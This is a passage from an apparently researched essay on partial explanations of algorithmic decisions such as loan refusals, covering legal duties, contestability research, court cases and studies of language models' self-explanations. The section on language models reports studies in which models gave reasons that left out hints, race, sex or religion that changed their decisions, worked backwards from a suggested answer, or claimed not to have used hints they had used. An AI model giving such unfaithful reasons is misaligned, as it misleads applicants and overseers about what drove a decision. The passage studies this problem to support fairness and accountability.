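| GDPR | A significant, fully automated decision | "We used your past default and your employment gap. With only one of them, you would have got the loan." |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system, once the right takes effect for that system | "A model gave you a low score, mainly because you have both a default and a gap. Our loan officer agreed with it." |
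| American credit law | Any refusal of credit | "Past default; length of employment" |
| UK safeguards | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | "Our system refused your application automatically. You can comment, contest this or ask for a person to review it." |
| Australian duty | Programs that make significant decisions or contribute directly to them | In the privacy policy: "We use credit histories and employment records to decide loan applications by computer." |

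A woman could not learn from any of these statements whether the lender refuses women more often than men, because all five duties concern either one person's decision or the kinds of data used.

The AI Act instead deals with that problem through public authorities. Under the Omnibus's amendments, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation kept under the Act if they need it for their work. They must ask the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems, which can request the documents from the operator. This could give system-level information to bodies that know how to use it, but operators of high-risk systems do not have to produce most of the documentation until the postponed duties begin.

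The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for bias. Blattner and colleagues had only estimates of people's race, but the amended Act lets lenders use sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, when they have no other way of detecting discrimination. Organisations that only use a high-risk system are not required to do this, so a lender that doesn't want to know whether its system discriminates can choose not to use the data.

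### Can anyone check that organisations comply?

Even the simplest of these duties will be hard to check. If an Australian organisation's privacy policy does not mention automated decisions, the public cannot tell whether the organisation makes none, and so has nothing to disclose, or has failed to disclose them.

A regulator will have the same problem. It can easily read a thousand privacy policies and count those that mention automated decisions, but it has to examine the organisations themselves to find out which of the others should have mentioned them.

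Reasons given to individuals are even harder to monitor, because each letter goes to one person. An auditor could collect refusal letters and check that they contain specific reasons, but would need access to the lender's model to know whether the reasons were true. The Austrian firm did reply to CK, so a survey that counted replies would have recorded it as complying. The City of Vienna made much the same judgement when it declined to enforce the order.

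Her case also shows how long enforcement can take. The federal court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and more than five years later, in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what she was entitled to. The case was on hold for 14 months of that time because of the SCHUFA proceedings. Even then, it only went back to Vienna. Few people would litigate for that long over a contract for 10 euros a month, and a firm that knows this can send vague explanations at little risk.

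The AI Act relies on national authorities to do some of this work, and many countries have been slow to set them up. They had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority. A year later, FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reported that only a limited number had told the Commission which body would be their point of contact. It named Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, as well as Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, whose choices were not yet final. In a country without a working authority, an equality body that wants a lender's documentation has nobody to ask for it under the Act and must rely on its powers under national law.

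## Has partial information helped anyone challenge an algorithm?

CK, the Austrian phone customer, could dispute what the credit-rating firm told her because it contradicted the firm's own assessment. Many explanations give people nothing to dispute. If the invented lender tells a refused applicant, "Pay off your debts, stay in work for two years and apply again," the advice may be excellent, but it gives her no reason to think the refusal was wrong.

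### Advice for next time, or grounds for complaint

Following the lender's advice would be *recourse*, which means changing your circumstances to get a better result next time. Contestation is about whether the lender should have refused her at all. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that these aims require different counterfactuals. Someone seeking recourse needs to know about things she can change, such as her savings, while someone contesting a decision often needs to know about things she can't change, such as her race or age, because her complaint is that they should not have counted. A lender that tells her only what she can change will therefore leave out some of the counterfactuals most likely to expose an unfair refusal.

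Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, reviewed, corrected or run again. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. This is a fairly low standard, but they find that counterfactuals often fail to meet it.

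### Which errors can a counterfactual reveal?

Counterfactuals are most useful when a model uses a fact that it should not. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers who screened applicants by personality test. His argument that the tests kept him from getting the jobs depended on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with better results. He would also have had to show that his illness had lowered his results and, using reports from earlier jobs, that it did not affect his work. Someone who learned "If you had been white, you would have got an interview" would need much less further evidence.

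An employer is unlikely to volunteer that sentence. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, who would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. A program that looks for the smallest change might report only the year of experience. They argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it isn't the smallest change. The search is harder when characteristics combine. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check. Even a complete search would not show that the invented lender refuses women disproportionately, because its model has no input for sex.

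A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about a particular person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that the model would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. The pattern makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can argue that the model is wrong about him, but only if he happens to get this counterfactual and knows enough medicine to see what is wrong with it.

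Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would spot the mistake if the bank told her the ratio she needed and she knew that hers was already lower. A counterfactual about her savings would not help her find it. The same could happen to a refused applicant whose file at the invented lender contains someone else's default. The applicant could spot the mistake if told "Without the default, you would have got the loan", but not if told only "Without the gap, you would have got the loan", although both statements are true. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask applicants to confirm its records.

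For other errors, they propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model, a limited number of times. Behm could then have asked about his personality test, and the employer could not have steered him towards a harmless answer. They limit the number because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. But a person with only a few questions needs to know which ones to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who knows her own habits but not which of them matter. They would give her a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the model's past mistakes. This would help, but counterfactuals would lose much of their appeal, which was that they were cheap and anyone could use them.

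### What would justify reversing a decision?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask for more than grounds for a review. They want to know what evidence should make a lender change its decision by its own standards. Let y = 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let x be the true facts about her and x̃ the facts in her file. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with those facts repays, p̂ the model's estimate of it, and τ the lender's threshold. They define three decisions:

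- the *normatively correct* decision: approve if y = 1
- the *epistemically correct* decision: approve if p(x) > τ
- the actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

A loan refusal is normatively contestable if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically contestable if an accurate model, given the true facts, would have approved her. "Normative" here refers to the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not that aim is fair.

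The two can come apart. Here are three people whom the invented lender refuses because their files show both a default and a gap, assuming that its predicted probabilities are accurate:

| The refused applicant | Normatively contestable? | Epistemically contestable? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a default and a gap, and would have repaid | Yes | No, because only 40% of such people repay |
| Has only a gap, and would have repaid | Yes | Yes, because 85% of such people repay |
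| Has only a gap, and would not have repaid | No | Yes, for the same reason |

Nobody can tell at the time whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so in practice she has to argue about the facts and the model.

Freiesleben and colleagues find that common explanation methods give a rejected applicant little basis for a challenge. They trained a decision tree on German credit records. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved him for 1,382. LIME, one of the explanation methods, also showed that asking for more money counted in his favour. Borrowing 38 marks more should not make anyone a better risk, so the model must be wrong somewhere. But the mistake could be approving the larger loan, in which case the refusal was right.

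The researchers prove that this problem is general. Even if a person's intuition about similar cases is correct, a counterfactual that conflicts with it shows only that the model decides wrongly about her or about someone similar. A conflict with LIME shows even less, because a score can be wrong without changing any decision. They reach a similar result for Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts such that the model almost always makes the same decision about similar people who share them. In their example, a simpler tree refused everyone who had certain kinds of checking account and wanted to borrow for more than 31 months. By the researchers' rule of thumb, some of those people had enough savings to qualify. If the rule is right, the tree is wrong about some of them, but not necessarily about the person who asked for the explanation.

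The tree that favored the larger loan was also a poor model. It got about 68% of the test cases right, while approving everyone would have got about 70% right. An applicant who found this oddity would have had a good reason to ask for a review, which is all that Huang and Grote require. Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from the difference between reopening a decision and reversing it.

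Freiesleben and colleagues think that three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender could have trained 100 such models, and 30 would approve an applicant while 70 would refuse her. If she deserves approval, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 30 are. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

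chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

The smaller of two shares cannot be more than half, so this guarantee cannot show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. It is a strong reason for a person to review the case, but a weak one for reversing the decision automatically. The lender would also have to train the extra models.

Incorrect data is the simplest ground for reversing a decision. If an applicant proves that the default in her file is not hers, and the corrected file would get her the loan, the lender must approve her or reject its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend showing people their data and letting them run the model with different values.

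The third kind is *overruling evidence*, relevant facts the model didn't use. A student accused of cheating might produce her handwritten notes and early drafts. A loan applicant might show that she spent her employment gap caring for a parent and has worked steadily since.

To support this, Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more facts never increases the average number of wrong decisions. The proof resembles Good's theorem but works only for a threshold of 0.5, because it counts wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally. The invented lender's threshold is 0.75. The lender approves everyone with a default and no gap, and is wrong about the 20% who fail to repay. Suppose new evidence splits this group into two equal halves, with repayment rates of 90% and 70%. The lender now refuses the half with the 70% rate, so it is wrong about 10% of the first half and 70% of the second,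 or 40% of the whole group.

The lender still gains. If turning away a good customer costs it 1 and a bad loan costs it 3, a threshold of 0.75 makes sense, and its average cost from mistakes falls from 0.60 to 0.50. But 35% of the group are now refused loans they would have repaid, whereas nobody was before. More evidence helps the lender pursue its own aims, but may not reduce the number of people it wrongly refuses. An applicant who can choose whether to submit evidence is safer, unless the lender starts to treat her silence as a bad sign.

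### A right to test the model

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, treats contestation as a process that can break down at several points, and defines a contestation failure as any structural barrier to a meaningful challenge. He lists five types, which could all happen at the invented lender:

| Failure | At the invented lender |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The applicant gets no reason for the refusal |
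| Explanation without evidence | She reads "past default" but cannot see the record or test the model |
| Evidence without a forum | She proves that the default is not hers, but nobody accepts appeals |
| A forum without standards | An appeals officer can refuse her again for any reason |
| Standards without remedies | The officer agrees with her, but the refusal stands |

Stewart argues that most research and regulation deals with opacity, while he concentrates on explanations given without evidence. He proposes that people should be able to test the version of the model that made the decision, using about 50 altered copies of their own case. In his example, an employer's software rejects Maria, aged 58, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. If she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference on appeal.

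Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025 to find out whether evidence matters more than explanations. In the cases that had finished, people who obtained evidence won 101 of 109, and people who obtained none won 1 of 11. Among those with evidence, the quality of the operator's explanation made almost no difference. The four people who got detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

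Stewart warns that these figures do not show that evidence causes success, since lawyers may turn down cases they can't prove, and claimants with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. His classification is also a problem, because he did it alone and counted borderline claimants as having partial evidence if they could make specific claims about the system. People who can do that would probably do better in court anyway. His tables give either 11 or 13 finished cases without evidence, but his list of cases contains 14. Three of those 14 failed because the dispute had to go to private arbitration, which concerns the forum rather than the evidence. His argument that people need a chance to test a decision is convincing without the percentages.

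### Whose experts?

Someone has to interpret the evidence once people have it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that explanations meant to empower citizens can make them dependent in new ways. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents how to keep their child, perhaps by giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents would know what to do, but they could not question the advice and would hardly dare to ignore it, so the state would gain power over their private lives.

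Publishing details of the model creates a different dependence. Most people can't understand the details, so they rely on experts to select and translate them, who are often contractors from the company that built the system. Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk to children reported to a Pennsylvania county's child welfare service. The county published much of its data and its methods, and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased against Black families, and the people most affected can't settle the matter themselves.

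Pamuk would rather have officials justify the whole system in public: what it is for, which errors they chose to accept, and who gains and loses. She thinks this worked in the United Kingdom in 2020, when A-level exams were cancelled because of the pandemic and an algorithm predicted students' grades, partly from their schools' past results. Nearly 40% of students got lower grades than they expected. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep to past averages, and people could see how that choice had hurt good students at large state schools. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

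The government's explanation surely helped people decide whom to blame, but students were already angry about their grades. They could compare the grades with what they had expected, so they knew something was wrong before they understood why, as Jamie Hansson did when she saw her husband's credit limit.

### Four challenges compared

Courts, journalists and regulators have since dealt with algorithms whose workings the people affected could see only in part.

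| Case | What people knew | Who obtained it | What it made possible | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis* | A defendant's risk scores and the answers behind them | The defendant, from a report to the court | An appeal, which he lost, and warnings to later judges | How the software weighed the answers |
| Houston teachers | Their scores, and that nobody could verify them | The teachers and their union, by suing | A settlement that protected jobs | A way to recalculate a teacher's score |
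| Rotterdam welfare checks | The model and the data used to train it | Journalists, mainly through public-records requests | Tests of the model on invented people | A remedy for people the city had already investigated |
| Uber drivers | At first, little more than an accusation of fraud | Drivers and their union, using data protection law | Court orders to explain, and later a fine | A final result, because the fine is under appeal |

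Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned that COMPAS had rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the rating because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It accepted that he could not see how COMPAS calculated the scores, but noted that he could check the answers and criminal record they were based on, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

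Loomis saw his individual risk scores, which count as partial evidence under Stewart's own definition, yet Stewart lists him among the people who obtained no evidence. Loomis also had a description of the system and most of the facts behind his scores. With this information he could have corrected a conviction recorded in error, but he could not have shown that COMPAS gave too much weight to an accurately recorded one.

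Data on outcomes achieved more than this case-level information did. In May 2016, two months before the ruling, ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It had obtained their COMPAS scores through a public-records request and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who were not charged, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Rudin's criticism of ProPublica's linear model does not affect these figures, which can be calculated without knowing how COMPAS works. The company replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. That claim and ProPublica's figures can both be true if the groups' rates of rearrest differ.

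The Wisconsin court cited ProPublica's analysis and ordered that judges receive written warnings with COMPAS scores, including one about possible racial disparities. Loomis's sentence did not change, and the analysis's error rates for thousands of people in Florida could not show that COMPAS was wrong about him.

The Houston teachers faced similar secrecy and did better. Their school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal judge rejected most of their claims but let them pursue the claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. The district conceded that teachers could not verify their scores. It had also told them that it would not correct an individual teacher's score, because it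 would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results.

The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. This supports Pamuk's point that disclosure may help only experts, and sometimes not even them. But this expert worked for the teachers, and his failure was useful evidence. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, although nobody had explained the scores any better. The lawsuit had forced the district to defend a procedure that left teachers no way to find a mistake.

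A Dutch court reasoned similarly in 2020 about SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to look for welfare and tax fraud. The court could not check how the risk model worked because the state had not disclosed it, and ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. Stewart lists this as a success with full access to evidence, but the claimants won largely because the state had kept the model secret. If SyRI and Loomis swapped places in his main table, the success rate without evidence would double from 9% to 18%. Claimants can therefore win because of secrecy if the law makes the operator justify it.

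Journalists learned much more about a fraud model in Rotterdam. The city had used it to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, and stopped in 2021 after outside criticism. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and published their findings in 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. They ran the model, which had 315 inputs, on invented people and changed their characteristics, much as both Stewart and Freiesleben and colleagues would let individuals do. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

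In this case, the journalists could make their findings because they had access to the model. A welfare recipient with a list of 315 inputs could not have guessed which ones counted against her, or by how much. The journalists were also experts independent of the city and its contractors, the kind of intermediary that Pamuk's argument allows for. Their findings came too late to stop the investigations.

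The Uber drivers started with the least information. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without giving them enough detail to respond. The drivers used European data protection law to demand their data and an explanation of how Uber's systems had made the decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with them. It was not convinced that Uber's staff had done more than a token review, and it rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding the information.

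Stewart lists the Dutch litigation by drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola as four successes, but winning access to an explanation did not end the drivers' dispute. In August 2026, after Stewart's list ends, the Dutch regulator fined Uber 825 million euros following complaints from drivers. If the fine survives the appeal, the money will go to the state, and a driver who wants his account back will still need a separate remedy.

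### Getting more than the operator offers

In each of these cases, the people affected or someone acting for them used the law to get information the operator had not offered. Their legal powers depended on who ran the algorithm. Journalists could use public-records laws against Rotterdam and Broward County, and the Houston teachers could invoke a constitutional right to fair procedure because their employer was a public body. Neither power would help much against a private lender. European data protection law, however, gave the Uber drivers a right to information from a private company.

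People who challenged an algorithm often had a little information to start with. The teachers knew their scores, and the drivers knew that Uber had accused them of fraud, so they had something specific to dispute. A loan applicant who knows only that she was refused would find it harder to persuade a lawyer or regulator to take up her case. If the refusal letter says "past default" and she has never defaulted, that may be enough to start a case. If she did default but thinks the lender gives it too much weight, she will need figures on other applicants or a way to test the model.

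## Do language models' own explanations count as partial explanations?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce fluent reasons for any decision, whereas COMPAS and the Houston teachers' software produced only scores. Employers already use language models to screen job applications. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) point out in *Can AI Judge You?* that this screening can affect which applicants get attention even when a recruiter makes the final decision.

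Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model, which reads an application and writes, "Refused, because of a past default and an employment gap." This is a partial explanation, and would make a good refusal letter, only if the default and the gap actually led to the refusal. No one can tell from the sentence alone whether they did.

### Where the reasons come from

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which word, or piece of a word, should come next, given all the text so far. It produces the word "Refused" this way, and then the reasons for the refusal. Its training and the preceding text make those reasons likely output. No part of the program records which facts led to the decision and prints them out afterwards.

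In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59, and traced its internal activity. The model ran two calculations in parallel, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other working out that it ended in 5, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

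They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying the 1. Similarly, people who write about refused loans mention bad debts, so a model could easily give that as its reason for refusing a loan, whatever had affected its decision.

### Reasons before the answer and after it

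An operator can ask a language model for its reasons before or after the decision. Only reasoning written beforehand can influence the decision, because the model uses its earlier text as input when it produces the answer. Researchers call this reasoning a *chain of thought*, and developers train *reasoning models* to write long ones before they answer.

One way to test whether a chain of thought mattered is to replace it with three dots and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the reasoning contributed to the answer but may still have left out other influences. For example, a model judging an application can still read all of it when it answers, so the applicant's name could affect the decision directly or by changing what the model writes in its reasoning.

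A model can even work backwards from a suggested answer to produce its reasoning, though the reasoning comes first on the page. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved finding the cosine of a large number and multiplying it by 5, and added that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Internally, it had divided the suggested answer by 5 to get a cosine that would produce it.

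Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested three commercial models on résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer and the models answered only yes or no, their interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points. The difference disappeared when the models reasoned first, but came back when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. But in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés from Singapore and found that asking for explanations may increase bias. If an operator tests a model without asking for reasons, the results may therefore not hold when the model is used with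 them.

### Changing a fact that should not matter

The standard way to check stated reasons is to change one fact and see what happens. The lender could do it in four steps:

1. Choose a fact that should not affect the decision, such as the applicant's sex.
2. Write two versions of each application, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's.
3. Run the model on both versions and keep the pairs in which the decision changed.
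4. Count how many of those pairs came with reasons that cite the applicant's sex.

| | The reasons cite the fact | The reasons leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the fact changes the decision | A disclosed influence | A hidden influence |
| Changing the fact does not change the decision | Possibly a false reason | No sign of a problem |

The reason in the bottom row may be false, but isn't necessarily, because a fact can matter without changing the decision. In the lender's original formula, a default takes 0.15 off the score of an applicant with no gap, but she gets the loan either way.

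*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation *incomplete* if it omits something that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites something that did not. A partial explanation is incomplete by definition, so the lender's sentence can still count as one if it leaves out an influence, but not if it is unsound, because then the reason it gives is false.

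Luo and colleagues reproduce an example in which an older model, GPT-3.5, chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. With only the candidates' sexes swapped, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mostly cited skills and age, and never mentioned sex. One praised the younger woman's problem-solving skills, and another, from the swapped version, praised the older woman's experience.

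A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single changed decision proves little. Researchers compare many pairs of decisions instead. If the fact makes no difference, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. When they changed a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. For one applicant, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version of the application and as outweighed by the applicant's strengths in the other. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

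That percentage probably exaggerates the problem. The published figures imply that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 against. If the 130 were due to chance, about 130 of the 220 probably were too. That leaves about 90 that depended on religion, and for the rest it was correct to leave religion out of the explanation. But only about 43 explanations (12.4% of 350) mentioned religion, so even if all of them were among those 90 cases, more than half of the 90 explanations omitted it.

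### What the tests have found

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes early evidence from Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models by planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

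Young used the same kinds of hint to test 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. These rates are rough, because in earlier work Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

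An applicant may see only the final answer, which would be less informative than the chain of thought. In a keyword count, acknowledgments of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

The results are no better for hiring, which is closer to a loan application than exam questions with planted hints are. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex in any of these cases. They suggest that chains of thought may be more faithful for hard problems, which a model can't solve without working through them. With a résumé, a model can easily decide first and then find a plausible reason.

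| Study | Model | What the researchers changed | How often the text named it when the decision or answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025), reported by Young | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A hint in an exam question | 25% |
| The same | DeepSeek-R1 | The same | 39% |
| Young | 12 public models | The same | 39.7% to 89.9% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | A user's opinion about the answer | 22.5% |
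| The same | Gemma-4-12B | The same | 12.0% |
| Karvonen and Marks | Claude Sonnet 4 | Signs of race or sex on a résumé | 0 of 63 |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Religion in a loan application | 12.4% |

Some of these models were no longer the newest when the researchers published. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different tasks and ways of counting. They also cover only the cases in which the change made a difference, so they do not show that most of the models' decisions had hidden causes.

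Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found little or no bias based on names. Where researchers do find bias, its direction varies. Karvonen and Marks found that it favoured women and Black candidates, while Tan and colleagues found that it favoured men with markers of Chinese or white ethnicity. A lender therefore can't rely on another organisation's test, even of the same model. Roy and colleagues also found that the models' decisions often didn't match the justifications given for them. At least a careful reader can sometimes notice this mismatch without running the model.

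### Is leaving something out the same as being wrong?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests are too harsh. A language model performs a huge number of operations at once, and a few sentences have to leave most of them out. An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be merely incomplete.

The evidence for this comes from three small models. At least 80% of their chains of thought failed the hint test, but many of those passed a different test. For one model, replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in up to 60% of the cases that failed the hint test, so the written reasoning did affect the result. But this doesn't show that the reasoning named every factor that affected the answers. A refused applicant who suspects that her sex counted against her also needs to know whether the explanation left anything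 out.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models produce many explanations of each answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two models. For two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference. Even the 90% figure doesn't show that a single explanation is likely to mention the hint, and an applicant gets only one letter. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent attempts would include at least one mention 89% of the time.

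The omissions in language models' explanations may not be random, which would make them matter more. In Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring test, the models' explanations mentioned some influences on the decision, such as how near a candidate lived and whether she had worked abroad. They more often left out sex and race, the influences a rejected candidate would most want to know about.

A model can also mention a fact and deny that it mattered. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models used a hint to answer a question but wrote that they had seen no hint. Arcuschin and colleagues count a fact as mentioned even when the reasoning dismisses it as "not a factor". Their test would therefore give a model credit for writing that religion was irrelevant, even if religion had changed the decision. That statement would be worse for the applicant than silence, because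 it could persuade her to drop a justified complaint.

### Looking inside the model

Tools that read a model's internal activity don't depend on what the model writes. To trace the addition and the cosine, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that roughly reproduces Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity using 30 million *features*, internal signals, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". The researchers mapped the features that contributed most to an answer. They checked the map by suppressing features in the original model and seeing whether its output changed as expected.

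For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced its internal signal for Texas with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento". The changed answer is much stronger evidence that the model had used the idea of Texas than the model's own explanation would be.

The view is still very partial. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are their successes. Their replacement model is also a kind of surrogate, so it may match the original's output without working the same way. In the cosine example, they could see that the model worked back from the hint, but not why it used the hint at all.

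An operator can sometimes act on a small part of this activity without understanding the rest. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's average internal activity on texts that signalled different races or sexes, and used the difference to locate the signals for both. They held those signals at a neutral midpoint while the model screened résumés. In four public models, this reduced gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 points to less than 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents a model over the internet usually does not have.

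### Making the stated reasons the real ones

Nobody can yet fully explain a large language model, so a lender that uses one has to work with partial explanations. The model's own stated reasons cost the lender the least to produce and are the only ones an applicant can easily read. They can be useful even if they misstate how the model reached its decision, because she can check the facts they cite against her own records. But correcting an error may not get her the loan if that fact did not affect the decision.

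Relying on a model's stated reasons alone may leave readers worse informed. Luo and colleagues had a second model predict how Gemma-4-12B would answer related questions. Its predictions were worse when it was given Gemma's explanation than when it was given only the answer. European and American law also require a lender's reasons to reflect how it made the decision, so a lender that copies a model's explanation into its letters without testing it doesn't know whether it is complying.

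The lender can test the facts in the sentence. It can rerun the application several times without the default and several times without the gap. If both changes usually lead to an approval, both reasons are sound. To find reasons missing from the sentence, the lender would have to change other facts, and it might not think of the right ones. Arcuschin and colleagues used another language model to suggest facts to change, and found that two models favoured loan applicants who wrote formally.

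Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the reasons. A second model lists the facts in the application and deletes any that the first model's explanation does not give as reasons. The first model then decides again in a new session, seeing only the remaining facts. If it based its first decision on the applicant's name but cited only her default and her gap, it can no longer use the name.

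In their tests with planted opinions, the researchers measured the correlation between each piece of information's influence and how often the explanations credited it, where 1 is perfect. Deleting the uncredited information raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for the other. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion helped much less. The deletion method depends on the second model deleting the right things, and on the first model crediting the same facts when it decides again. It also doesn't remove false reasons.

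Details that hint at a fact can remain after the fact itself is deleted. The résumés in Tan and colleagues' experiment had no names, but the models could still infer ethnicity and sex from details such as languages and hobbies. In the lender's case, the second model could remove the applicant's name and every mention of her sex. The explanation "past default and employment gap" could then be both sound and complete, but the gap would still count against women more often than men.

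## When should an interpretable model replace the black box?

The lender could start with a model that people can read, rather than test a language model's reasons and rerun it until they fit. Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, and she thinks operators should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so nobody has to check whether the explanation matches the model.

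### Three rules instead of 130 factors

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A program called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, for a short list of rules to do the same job:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
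3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On those records, the rules and COMPAS made each kind of error at similar rates. CORELS picks the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule gets in only if it cuts errors by at least one percentage point.

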